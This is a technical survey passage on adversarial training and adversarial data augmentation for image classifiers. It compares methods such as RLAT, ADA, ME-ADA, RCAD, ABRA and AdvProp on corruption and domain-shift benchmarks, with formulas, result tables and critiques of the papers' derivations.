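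On its own, RLAT improves little on ℓ2 adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 it reached 84.1% corruption accuracy, against 83.4% for ℓ2 adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was lower (93.1% against 93.6%). Most of the gain came from the noise corruptions. RLAT's corruption accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 points over three random seeds, so the gain is probably real. On ImageNet-100, RLAT had 86.5% clean accuracy and 48.8% corruption accuracy.

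RLAT is more useful when combined with data augmentation. AugMix blends several randomly distorted versions of a picture, and an optional consistency term penalises the network if its predictions for them differ. DeepAugment distorts pictures by passing them through an image-to-image network. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with RLAT.

| Dataset and augmentation | Clean, without | Clean, with | Corrupted, without | Corrupted, with |
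|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DeepAugment | 94.1 | 93.6 | 85.3 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10, AugMix | 95.0 | 94.8 | 86.6 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-10, AugMix and consistency | 95.0 | 94.8 | 88.6 | 89.6 |
| ImageNet-100, AugMix | 86.7 | 86.8 | 52.3 | 54.8 |
| ImageNet-100, AugMix and consistency | 88.4 | 87.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 |
| ImageNet-100, stylised pictures | 86.6 | 86.5 | 53.7 | 54.3 |
| ImageNet-100, adversarial noise | 85.9 | 85.3 | 57.7 | 58.3 |

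Corruption accuracy rises by 0.6 to 2.5 points in every row. Clean accuracy falls in all but one, usually by a few tenths of a point, but by 1.3 points for the strongest ImageNet-100 combination. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training reaches 95.1% on clean images and 74.6% on corrupted ones. AugMix with RLAT lowers clean accuracy by 0.3 points and raises corruption accuracy by about 14. AugMix alone accounts for most of that gain. The rest does not require the perceptual distance, since AugMix with plain ℓ2 adversarial training reached 88.3% on corruptions, within 0.2 points of the RLAT version. The difference was larger with the consistency term, at 89.0% for ℓ2 and 89.6% for RLAT.

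*A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that limits which parts of the network learn from perturbed images, in order to protect clean accuracy. The method represents each class by one vector, which serves as both the centre of the class and its weights in the final layer. Only clean images update these vectors, while both clean and adversarial images train the layers beneath them. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the paper reports higher clean accuracy than other adversarial training methods and competitive accuracy on common corruptions. Those other methods lower clean accuracy, so the result does not imply that the method has higher clean accuracy than ordinary training.

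## Can samples made to raise the model's uncertainty stand in for unseen data?

Adversarial training with tiny pixel changes mostly improved resistance to noise, but many shifts change a picture far more than noise does. For example, a network trained on handwritten digits may have to read photographed house numbers, with colours, backgrounds and typefaces that its training pictures lacked. When developers can't collect the new pictures in advance, they can try to make substitutes by changing the training pictures a lot, in ways the current network handles badly, while keeping the labels.

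### A worst case over distributions

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, set this up as a search over whole distributions. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of the training data, θ the network's parameters and $L$ the loss. The aim is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P\,:\,D_\theta(P,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[L(\theta,x,y)\right],$$

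so the network should do well even on the worst distribution within a distance ρ of the source. In ordinary adversarial training every picture has its own limit ε. Here the limit applies to the average, so the search can move some pictures a long way and leave others alone.

The distance $D_\theta$ is a Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into another by moving its points. Moving a labelled picture $(x,y)$ to $(x',y')$ costs

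$$c_\theta = \tfrac12\,\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2^2 \;\text{ if } y=y', \qquad c_\theta=\infty \;\text{ otherwise},$$

where $g(x)$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer. The infinite cost means that labels never change. Measuring distance in the hidden layer instead of in pixels allows changes such as adding colour to a grey digit, which alters many pixels but need not alter the features much. Nothing in the formula checks that a person would still give the changed picture its old label, however. The method relies on the network's own features for that, and these come from the network that the developer is trying to improve.

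A search over all distributions is intractable, so the team replaced the hard limit with a penalty of weight γ:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_P\;\left\{\mathbb{E}_P\left[L(\theta,x,y)\right]-\gamma\,D_\theta(P,P_0)\right\}.$$

A large γ keeps the invented distribution close to the source, and a small γ lets it move further away. The penalised form is much easier to handle because the maximum over distributions equals an average of separate maxima, one for each training picture $(x_0,y_0)$:

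$$\phi_\gamma(x_0,y_0)=\max_x\left\{L(\theta,x,y_0)-\gamma\,c_\theta\big((x,y_0),(x_0,y_0)\big)\right\}.$$

The algorithm can therefore perturb pictures one at a time. On digits it works as follows.

1. Train the network for 100 steps on the current dataset.
2. Draw pictures from the dataset and change each one by 15 steps of gradient ascent on the loss minus the penalty.
3. Add the changed pictures to the dataset with their original labels.
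4. Repeat this K times, then go on training on the enlarged dataset.

Later rounds can start from pictures that earlier rounds already changed, so the shift accumulates. The original pictures stay in the dataset throughout.

For large γ, the method amounts to adding a penalty to the ordinary loss. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. If the loss is roughly linear nearby, the best change δ maximises $G^\top\delta-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2$. The solution is $\delta=G/\gamma$, and it raises the objective by $\|G\|^2/2\gamma$. In a network whose last layer has one weight vector $w_j$ per class and outputs probabilities $p_j$, this gives

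$$\phi_\gamma \approx L + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\Big\|\,w_y-\sum_j p_j w_j\Big\|_2^2 .$$

The theorem in the paper has 1/γ, but its proof gives 1/2γ. With two classes the norm equals $(1-p_y)\,\|w_1-w_2\|$, so the penalty shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct answer. The approximation also assumes that every possible feature vector corresponds to some picture, which may not be true of real networks.

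### Digits and street scenes

Volpi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested it on four other digit collections: SVHN (photographed house numbers), MNIST-M (MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds), SYN (computer-generated digits) and USPS (handwritten digits from postal codes). With γ = 1 and four rounds, accuracy rose from 28.3% to 33.5% on SVHN, from 54.8% to 58.4% on MNIST-M and from 40.6% to 44.1% on SYN. It fell from 78.9% to 76.8% on USPS.

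Volpi and colleagues tried eleven values of γ with one to four rounds each, and USPS accuracy was below the baseline in all 44 settings. The drops are mostly one or two points, about as large as the variation between runs, and all 44 comparisons share a single baseline, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They suggest that USPS closely resembles MNIST, while a search for the worst case moves away from such nearby data, and they suspect a trade-off between accuracy on distant and nearby domains. If they are right, accuracy on MNIST itself could also fall, but their tables cover only the other four datasets.

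The value of γ made little difference. With two rounds, SVHN accuracy was 32.7% at γ = 0.000001 and 29.9% at γ = 10,000, with no steady trend. At the smallest values the penalty is close to zero, so the 15 gradient steps probably limit how far a picture moves. The experiments therefore support making large, loss-raising changes to the training data more than they support the theory about a controlled distance. Since nobody can know the right γ in advance, the team also trained seven networks with different values and used whichever was most confident on each test picture. This raised accuracy further on the distant collections but not on USPS.

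They also compared their method with ADDA, an adaptation method that trains on unlabelled pictures from the target collection. ADDA was clearly better on USPS and slightly better on MNIST-M. On SYN, training with the invented pictures gave higher accuracy than ADDA reached with a large number of real ones.

In a further experiment, networks labelled every pixel of computer-generated street scenes. They were scored by mean intersection over union, the overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area, averaged over classes. Each network trained on one place in one condition, such as fog or winter. When the training scenes came from a highway, scores in two unseen towns rose in all 50 tests. For example, the network trained on the highway at night went from 13.9 to 24.8 on night scenes in a city modelled on New York. When the training scenes came from that city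 in spring, scores fell in nine of ten tests. The benefit evidently depends on the source data, and a developer without target images cannot directly check which case applies.

### Adding entropy to the search

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness*, kept this algorithm and added the model's uncertainty to the quantity that the search maximises. They call the result ME-ADA and the version without entropy ADA. If $h(x)$ is the prediction entropy for picture $x$, each step of the search is

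$$x \leftarrow x+\eta\,\nabla_x\left\{L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\,h(x)-\gamma\,c_\theta\big((x,y),(x_0,y)\big)\right\}.$$

The step size is η. The weight β sets how strongly the search favours uncertain predictions, and γ again weights the penalty for distance from the original features. Setting β to zero gives ADA. The digit experiments used β = 10 and γ = 1. The changed pictures keep their original labels, and the model trains on them with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. ME-ADA therefore raises the model's uncertainty when it makes a sample and usually lowers it when it trains on that sample. EntProp, by contrast, uses entropy to select which training samples to perturb.

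A case with two classes shows what β changes. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct class and $s=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ the corresponding score. Leaving out the distance penalty, the slope of the search objective with respect to $s$ is

$$-(1-p)\,(1+\beta\,p\,s).$$

Without the entropy term, the slope is $-(1-p)$, so the search always lowers $p$, but very slowly when the network is confident. At $p=0.99$ and β = 10, the second factor is about 46, so the first step moves the picture about 46 times as far as it would without the entropy term. At this β, the slope reaches zero when $p$ is about 0.44, so with small steps the search stops just past the decision boundary, whereas the plain loss would keep pushing the picture into the wrong class.

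The entropy term moves confident samples faster and also stops them near the boundary. Either effect could improve robustness. Giving ADA larger steps would help separate the two effects, because larger steps would speed up the search without stopping samples at the boundary.

### The information-bottleneck argument

Zhao and colleagues derive the entropy term from the information bottleneck, the principle that an internal representation $Z$ of an input $X$ should keep what predicts the label and discard the rest. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much information $Z$ contains about $X$. They add β times this quantity to the loss. The network minimises this sum, and the search maximises it. The search should then find pictures that the network cannot compress well, which they take as a sign of a large shift.

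Nobody can compute $I(X;Z)$ exactly for large images, so they look for a lower bound. Let $\hat Y$ be the predicted label. Computing $\hat Y$ from $Z$ cannot add information about $X$, which gives

$$I(X;Z)\;\ge\; I(X;\hat Y)=H(\hat Y)-H(\hat Y\mid X).$$

Here $H(\hat Y)$ is the entropy of the predicted labels across the dataset, and $H(\hat Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the predicted label that remains given the input. A fixed network assigns each input one class, so the derivation sets $H(\hat Y\mid X)$ to zero, leaving only $H(\hat Y)$. It then approximates $H(\hat Y)$ by the average of $h(x)$ over the pictures.

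This last step undermines the argument. If we sample each label from the network's predicted probabilities, the average of $h(x)$ is exactly $H(\hat Y\mid X)$, the term that the derivation has just set to zero. Raising this average therefore increases the quantity subtracted in the formula. The table shows the problem for two equally likely inputs and two classes, with quantities in bits (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

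| Predictions for the two inputs | Entropy of the labels overall | Average prediction entropy | Information about the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The label identifies which input the network received when the predictions are confident. The even predictions have the maximum average entropy, but their label gives no information about the input.

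The argument still fails if $\hat Y$ is the most probable class, as the assumption of a deterministic network requires. Suppose the network outputs (0.51, 0.49) for both inputs. It then assigns both to the same class, so $\hat Y$ has zero entropy, but the average prediction entropy is almost one bit. If the network also gives both inputs the same internal representation, $I(X;Z)$ is zero. The average prediction entropy is therefore not a lower bound on $I(X;Z)$, which the search is supposed to increase.

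Zhao and colleagues justify the approximation by Jensen's inequality, which shows that, for sampled labels, the average of $h(x)$ is at most $H(\hat Y)$. But $H(\hat Y)$ equals the mutual information only when this average is zero, and the search is designed to make it large.

They extend the result to networks that are nearly deterministic. If the joint distribution of inputs and labels is within ε of a deterministic one, with ε no more than 0.5, then $H(\hat Y\mid X)$ is at most $\varepsilon\ln(|\mathcal Y|^3/\varepsilon)$, where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of classes (this ε is unrelated to the perturbation radius). Predictions of (0.5, 0.5) are at a distance of 1, so the bound does not cover them. The bound is also loose, since with ten classes and ε = 0.1 it allows 0.92 nats, 40% of the maximum. A further result bounds the error in estimating $H(\hat Y)$ from a finite sample, but $H(\hat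 Y)$ is the entropy of the averaged predictions, not the average of their entropies.

The method still has a more modest justification. The step from distributions to single pictures holds for any continuous objective, so the update rule does search for the worst case of loss plus entropy, subject to the distance penalty. The current network is unsure about the resulting samples, and training on them with their correct labels may improve the decision boundary. The information bottleneck does not show that these samples resemble unseen data. The whole procedure also does not solve a single minimax problem, because the training phase minimises cross-entropy with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and leaves out the entropy term.

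### What the entropy term gained

Zhao and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with three rounds. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over ten runs.

| Method | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.95 | 55.96 | 43.85 | 79.92 |
| ADA | 35.70 | 58.65 | 47.18 | 80.40 |
| ME-ADA | 42.00 | 63.98 | 49.80 | 79.10 |

Adding the entropy term to ADA raises accuracy by 6.3 points on SVHN and by less on MNIST-M and SYN. On USPS, ME-ADA is 0.8 points below ordinary training. This gap is a little under two standard errors, so it is weak evidence of a loss, but it matches the direction of the drops in the earlier experiment. A variant that averages the entropy over several networks sampled from a distribution of weights reached 81.0% on USPS and 42.6% on SVHN, so a loss on nearby data is not inevitable.

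Ordinary training reached 31.95% on SVHN here and 28.3% in the original experiments, which also used 10,000 MNIST pictures and a small convolutional network. The gain from ADA on SVHN is about as large as this difference between baselines, and the gain from ME-ADA is much larger.

On PACS, ME-ADA averaged 72.2% accuracy over the four domains, compared with 69.9% for ADA and 68.7% for ordinary training on the pooled source domains. ME-ADA beat ADA by about three points each on art paintings, photos and sketches, but barely changed accuracy on cartoons. Accuracy on photos was 88.5% with ordinary training, 85.1% with ADA and 88.6% with ME-ADA.

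PACS is an easier test than the digits because the network trains on three domains and starts from ImageNet weights. Zhao and colleagues also set β separately for each target, at 1 for art and photos and at 100 for cartoons and sketches. The comparison is fair if they chose these values on validation pictures from the source domains, but if they used accuracy on the target domain, the 72.2% overstates the accuracy a developer could expect on unseen data.

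The largest experiment trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. Average accuracy on the corrupted images was 71.0% with ordinary training, 75.1% with ADA and 80.5% with ME-ADA. On CIFAR-100-C, which applies the same corruptions to CIFAR-100, the figures were 44.4%, 48.6% and 52.3%. MixUp, which needs no adversarial attack, was close to ADA on both, at 76.5% and 47.4%.

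On a wide residual network, accuracy rose by about 25 points each on glass blur and on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, and fell slightly on fog, brightness and contrast. Those four gains account for about 6.7 points of the 10.2-point rise in the network's average accuracy. Zhao and colleagues report that most of the benefit is in high spatial frequencies, which is consistent with the Fourier account of noise and adversarial training.

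Their adversarial training baseline reached only 72.8%, so ME-ADA looks much stronger than keeping perturbed samples within a small radius. Tuning the radius removes most of that advantage. Kireev and colleagues gained 9.9 points with tuned ℓ2 adversarial training on a different wide residual network. The training settings also differ, so this does not show that the two methods perform equally well, but it gives little reason to think the entropy term helps with common corruptions in a way that well-tuned adversarial training cannot.

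### Training the model to be unsure

Neither the main tables nor the appendix of the ME-ADA paper give clean accuracy. The missing figures come from Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Unlearning*, who used ME-ADA as a baseline for a method with nearly the opposite training target. Their method, RCAD (reducing confidence along adversarial directions), takes one large step in the direction that raises the loss, and then trains the network to be uncertain about the result:

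$$\tilde x = x+\alpha\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y), \qquad \min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta,x,y)-\lambda\,h(\tilde x)\right].$$

The original picture keeps its label and its ordinary loss. The changed picture has no label, and the second term of the loss rewards predictions spread evenly across the classes. On most datasets the step size α was 0.5, about ten times the usual size for adversarial examples, and the weight λ was 0.02. The changed pictures no longer resemble the originals, so it is reasonable to drop the old label. Training takes up to 30% longer than ordinary training.

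Setlur and colleagues use a linear classifier with one informative feature and many noise features to explain how RCAD is meant to reduce overfitting. In a small training set, some noise features correlate with the label by chance, and ordinary training gives them weight. Let the labels be −1 and 1 and let the weight vector $w$ have length 1. The large step turns $x$ into $x-\alpha y w$, which lowers the margin $y\,w^\top x$ by exactly α. If α is close to the typical margin, most changed points land near the boundary along the informative feature. Points that remain far from the boundary do so mainly because of noise features. Raising the entropy at these points shrinks the weights on the noise features.

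If α is too small, the changed point still contains most of the informative feature, and raising its entropy reduces the weight on that feature. In a simulation with 20 training points, ordinary training reached at most 70% test accuracy, while RCAD with α = 0.7 reached 100%. With α = 0.01, the classifier depended more on noise than after ordinary training. The formal guarantee covers only linear classifiers under conditions on the noise, the step size and the number of samples. In a harder simulation with a two-layer network and 625 input dimensions, two of which were informative about the label, ordinary training reached 80.4%, ME-ADA 90.9% and RCAD 94.9%.

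### The effect on clean accuracy

The next table gives a ResNet-18's clean accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet, and "FGSM" means adversarial training with single-step perturbations.

| Training data | Ordinary | FGSM | ADA | ME-ADA | RCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 93.1 | 95.2 | 95.6 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4 | 73.2 | 76.5 | 77.1 | 77.3 |
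| CIFAR-100, 10,000 pictures | 60.4 | 57.6 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 pictures | 28.5 | 27.1 | 28.7 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.4 | 62.4 | 66.5 | 66.9 | 67.3 |
| SVHN | 97.5 | 95.4 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.6 |

RCAD has the highest clean accuracy in every row. ME-ADA matches or exceeds ordinary training everywhere except on SVHN, where it is 0.1 points lower. FGSM training lowers clean accuracy by 1.4 to 4 points, but its settings came from earlier work, and a smaller radius might have reduced it less.

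Setlur and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of at most ±0.12 points. On CIFAR-10 the interval is ±0.04, which implies that ten separately trained networks differed by only about six test pictures in 10,000. The intervals don't reflect every source of variation, since RCAD's accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 77.3% in one table and 77.7% in another, a difference twice as large as its lead over ME-ADA in the table above. Even so, a half-point loss on CIFAR-10 would be hard to reconcile with these figures for either method.

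The gains are smaller with a larger network. A WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100 reached 81.2% with ordinary training, 81.0% with ME-ADA and 81.4% with RCAD. In a preliminary test on ImageNet, further training of a ResNet-50 with RCAD gave 77.8%, compared with 77.5% with the ordinary loss.

It is less clear that the adversarial direction or the entropy term causes the gains. Label smoothing, which moves a small share of each label's probability to the other classes, raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 77.4% without perturbed pictures, about the same as RCAD. Combining the two gave 79.1%, so their gains do not fully overlap. Setlur and colleagues also applied label smoothing to pictures perturbed with RCAD's large step, which matched or beat RCAD on a few datasets. The large step and a less confident target seem to matter more than the exact form of the entropy term.

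The same team tested ordinary training, ME-ADA and RCAD on CIFAR-10-C without retuning anything. Both methods consistently beat ordinary training, by around 25 points on some corruptions, such as Gaussian noise and glass blur, and neither was systematically better. This is fairly good evidence that one set of training choices can raise corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10 without lowering clean accuracy. The benefit is hard to attribute to the treatment of labels, because ME-ADA trains the network to keep its prediction on the perturbed images, while RCAD trains it to be uncertain about them. Both may help by reducing the network's dependence on the features that the loss gradient picks out.

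### Perturbing feature statistics in cell images

Later work has moved the search from pixels to a network's internal statistics. Tong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening*, apply this approach to microscope pictures of human cells. The network must identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells received. Pictures from different experimental batches differ for technical reasons, and the test uses batches absent from training. Because the network trains on many batches, this setting is less strict than generalising from a single source.

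Their method, ABRA, builds on the observation that the mean and spread of each feature carry much of a picture's style. For a batch of features $X$ with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it computes

$$X' = (\sigma+\Delta\sigma)\,\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma}+(\mu+\Delta\mu), \qquad \Delta\mu=\epsilon_\mu\odot K_\mu,\quad \Delta\sigma=\epsilon_\sigma\odot K_\sigma .$$

The ϵ terms are drawn from a standard normal distribution, and ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication. Training alternates between two steps. The first freezes the network and adjusts the sizes $K$ to raise the loss. The second trains the network on clean and perturbed features with their original labels. ABRA adds a loss that pushes the classes apart and a penalty on differences between the clean and perturbed predictions. It doesn't perturb features at test time.

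The table gives percent accuracy on RxRx1-WILDS, a public benchmark of such pictures, averaged over five runs. DSU changes the statistics at random, AdvStyle changes them adversarially for each picture, and AdaBN recomputes the normalisation statistics from the test batch.

| Method | Held-out pictures from training batches | Unseen batches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.1 | 28.7 |
| DSU | 34.3 | 32.9 |
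| AdvStyle | 25.4 | 21.2 |
| ABRA | 51.5 | 39.6 |
| AdaBN | 42.5 | 40.4 |

Changing the statistics adversarially is evidently not enough to help, since AdvStyle lowered accuracy on both training and unseen batches, while DSU, which changes the statistics randomly, did much better. ABRA raised both accuracies, but it gained more on the training batches (17.4 points) than on unseen ones (10.9 points), so the gap between them grew from 5.4 to 11.9 points. This looks more like a generally better classifier than one specifically robust to new batches. The added losses may account for part of the improvement.

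AdaBN uses real unlabelled images from the new batch, so it can be compared directly with ABRA, which invents variation. On RxRx1-WILDS, AdaBN did slightly better than ABRA on unseen batches, and combining the two gave 39.3%, no better than either alone. The difference was much larger on RxRx1, a version of the dataset with six colour channels instead of three. AdaBN reached 86.0% on unseen batches there, compared with 74.6% for ABRA and 70.3% for ordinary training. Adding ABRA to AdaBN raised accuracy by only one point.

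## Do separate normalisation layers remove the cost in clean accuracy?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the drop is one or two percentage points even with a well-chosen perturbation radius. Xie and colleagues attributed much of this drop to batch normalisation. Their method, AdvProp (adversarial propagation), trains on both clean and perturbed images but uses separate batch normalisation layers for the perturbed ones. On ImageNet, it raised clean accuracy slightly and accuracy on corrupted images considerably. Later experiments support using some separate parameters for clean and perturbed images, but contradict much of the original explanation of why this helps.

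### The two-distribution hypothesis

AdvProp adds the ordinary loss and the adversarial loss together:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L(\theta,x,y)+\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right].$$

Earlier ImageNet networks trained on mixtures of clean and adversarial images had lost clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues suggested that the two kinds of image come from different distributions, so that a normalisation layer handling both computes statistics that fit neither.

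Suppose a feature has mean 0 on clean pictures and mean 2 on adversarial ones, with variance 1 in each group. If a layer pools equal numbers of both, the pooled mean is 1. The pooled variance is 2, because the distance between the groups adds 1 to the variance within them. The layer then maps the clean values to a mean of

$$\frac{0-1}{\sqrt{2}}\approx -0.71$$

and a standard deviation of about 0.71, instead of the 0 and 1 that batch normalisation is meant to produce. The adversarial values end up with a mean of +0.71. With a separate layer for each group, both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

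This offset alone doesn't have to do any harm. At test time the layer uses its stored estimates of the pooled mean and variance, so clean images get the same offset as in training, when the later layers could adapt to it. The hypothesis can explain a loss of clean accuracy only if the later layers can't handle both groups well at once.

Before building AdvProp, Xie and colleagues tried training on adversarial images first and clean images afterwards. They used EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks that runs from the small B0 to the large B7. B3 had 81.7% clean accuracy on ImageNet after ordinary training and 78.2% after training only on adversarial images. When they trained on adversarial images for 175 epochs and then switched to clean ones, B3 reached 81.5% and B7 reached 84.8%, which was 0.3 points higher than B7 reached with ordinary training. So training on adversarial images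 first can improve a large network's clean accuracy. However, the experiment is weak evidence about normalisation, because the second phase adjusts every weight in the network.

### How AdvProp works

Each training step of AdvProp goes as follows.

1. Draw a mini-batch of clean pictures.
2. Run PGD on these pictures to make an adversarial copy of each, with the network using its auxiliary normalisation layers.
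3. Pass the clean pictures through the network with the main normalisation layers and compute their loss.
4. Pass the adversarial copies through the same network with the auxiliary layers and compute their loss against the original labels.
5. Add the two losses and update all the weights.

Clean and adversarial images share the convolutions and all other layers except the normalisation layers. Each set of normalisation layers has its own means, variances, learned scale γ and learned shift β. The auxiliary set adds about 0.5% to the parameters of a B7 during training and nothing at test time.

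Xie and colleagues tried ℓ∞ radii from 1 to 4 on the 0–255 pixel scale, with a step size of 1. They used one PGD step at radius 1, and three, four and five steps at radii 2, 3 and 4. They trained all the networks, including the ordinary ones, with AutoAugment, an automatically chosen set of distortions such as rotation and shearing.

On EfficientNet-B7, AdvProp raised clean accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%. The next table gives results on shifted data without and with AdvProp. Lower mCE is better, and the other two columns show accuracy in percent.

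| Network | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 70.7 → 66.2 | 6.7 → 7.1 | 13.1 → 14.6 |
| B3 | 62.9 → 57.8 | 17.9 → 18.0 | 17.8 → 21.4 |
| B5 | 62.3 → 56.2 | 29.4 → 34.4 | 20.8 → 24.4 |
| B7 | 59.4 → 52.9 | 37.7 → 44.7 | 21.8 → 26.6 |

Performance on common corruptions improves at every network size. The improvement on ImageNet-A is at most 1.5 points up to B4 and at least 5 points from B5 onwards. A gain of 0.7 points in clean accuracy is too small to explain a fall of 6.5 in mCE, so the larger networks did become less sensitive to the corruptions.

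The clearest evidence for separate layers comes from ResNets. At radius 4, mixed training with shared normalisation lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points on ResNet-50, 1.8 on ResNet-101, 2.0 on ResNet-152 and 1.4 on ResNet-200. AdvProp, whose only architectural difference is its separate normalisation layers, raised clean accuracy on the same networks by 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8 points, respectively.

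### Model size and attack strength

The best attack strength for clean accuracy depends on network size. The table gives clean accuracy in percent. "Shared" means mixed training at radius 4 without auxiliary layers. Several entries are sums of a baseline and a difference that Xie and colleagues report, so they may be off by about 0.1.

| Network | Ordinary | Shared, ε = 4 | AdvProp, ε = 1 | AdvProp, ε = 4 |
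|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3 | 76.2 | 77.6 | 77.1 |
| B3 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| B5 | 83.7 | 83.8 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| B6 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| B7 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.0 | 85.2 |

Separate layers don't guarantee that training on strong perturbations preserves clean accuracy. On B0, AdvProp was 0.2 points worse than ordinary training at radius 4, but gained 0.3 points at radius 1. B6 and B7 did slightly better at radius 4 than at radius 1. At radius 6 with seven steps, B7 reached 85.3% with AdvProp, while with shared layers it fell from 85.1% to 85.0%.

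Xie and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong adversarial examples. They also describe AdvProp as a way to prevent overfitting, which would fit the larger gains in larger networks. A comparison with AutoAugment is consistent with this. Over a baseline with simpler preprocessing, AutoAugment alone added 0.5 points to both B0 and B7, while AdvProp alone added 0.3 to B0 and 0.9 to B7. Together they added 0.3 to B0 and 1.2 to B7, less than the sum of their separate gains, so their benefits overlap.

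For their headline results, the team reported each network's accuracy at the best of the four radii, which they chose using the same validation images they used to measure accuracy. This selection overstates the small gains. B3 gained between 0.1 and 0.2 points depending on the radius, or 50 to 100 of the 50,000 validation images. The B7 result is more reliable because accuracy was at least 85.0% at every radius.

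### Large networks gain without separate layers

Mixed training with shared layers raises B7's clean accuracy from 84.5% to 85.1%, and auxiliary layers add only 0.1 points to that. Training with shared layers stops lowering clean accuracy at around B5, which suggests that pooled statistics don't always harm training. Xie and colleagues argue that a powerful network can learn one internal representation that suits both clean and adversarial images, and that earlier studies used weaker networks and a much larger perturbation radius of 16. Network size can't be the whole reason, because ResNet-200 still lost 1.4 points with shared layers, and they suggest that architecture matters too.

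The auxiliary layers make a bigger difference to B7 on shifted data. Shared training lowered its mCE from 59.4 to 56.0, and AdvProp lowered it to 52.9, so about half of the improvement is possible without separate layers. On ImageNet-A, shared training raised accuracy by 2.7 points, from 37.7% to 40.4%, while AdvProp raised it by 7.0 points.

The result on CIFAR-10 is nearly the reverse. Kireev and colleagues got 82.9% corruption accuracy with AdvProp and 82.7% with plain ℓ∞ adversarial training, but AdvProp lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, compared with 1.8 for plain training. In that experiment, separate layers prevented most of the loss in clean accuracy but barely improved corruption accuracy.

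### Statistics or learned parameters?

An auxiliary layer separates both the measured means and variances and the learned scale and shift. The two-distribution hypothesis concerns the means and variances. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated one pair at a time, training ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with equal weight on the clean and adversarial losses. The table gives percent clean accuracy, with the network using its clean-picture statistics or parameters wherever it has separate ones.

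| Means and variances | Scale and shift | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 88.06 | 93.70 |
| Separate | Separate | 94.91 | 94.18 |
| Shared | Separate | 94.74 | 94.30 |
| Separate | Shared | 89.22 | 86.35 |

An ordinary ResNet-18 in the same study had 94.0% clean accuracy. At radius 8/255, full separation recovered 6.9 points of clean accuracy. Separating only the learned scale and shift recovered nearly as much, 6.7 points, while separating only the statistics recovered 1.2.

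Simple algebra gives one reason why. In the example with means of 0 and 2, a shared layer first turns each value $u$ into $(u-1)/\sqrt2$. Suppose the clean pictures then have the scale √2 and the shift 1, and the adversarial pictures have the scale √2 and the shift −1. The outputs are

$$\sqrt2\cdot\frac{u-1}{\sqrt2}+1=u \quad\text{(clean)},\qquad \sqrt2\cdot\frac{u-1}{\sqrt2}-1=u-2 \quad\text{(adversarial)}.$$

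These are the same values that separate statistics would have produced. A network with separate scales and shifts can therefore undo the effect of pooling if that helps, or treat the two groups differently in other ways. Separate statistics with a shared scale and shift instead force both groups to the same mean and variance at every layer.

The shared network at radius 16/255 kept 93.7% clean accuracy without any separation, but it had hardly learned to resist attacks. Its accuracy was 29.9% under a ten-step PGD attack like the one used in training, and only 0.5% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks. With full separation, the adversarial side of the network reached 23.1% under AutoAttack. The shared network had probably learned to handle the particular perturbations that its training attack produced, which did little to reduce its accuracy on clean images.

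Separate statistics matter for adversarial accuracy. At radius 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 7.0% with everything shared, 43.0% with only the statistics separate and 46.2% with full separation. The conclusion that statistics play a minor part holds for clean accuracy, but for adversarial accuracy it holds mainly at the larger radius.

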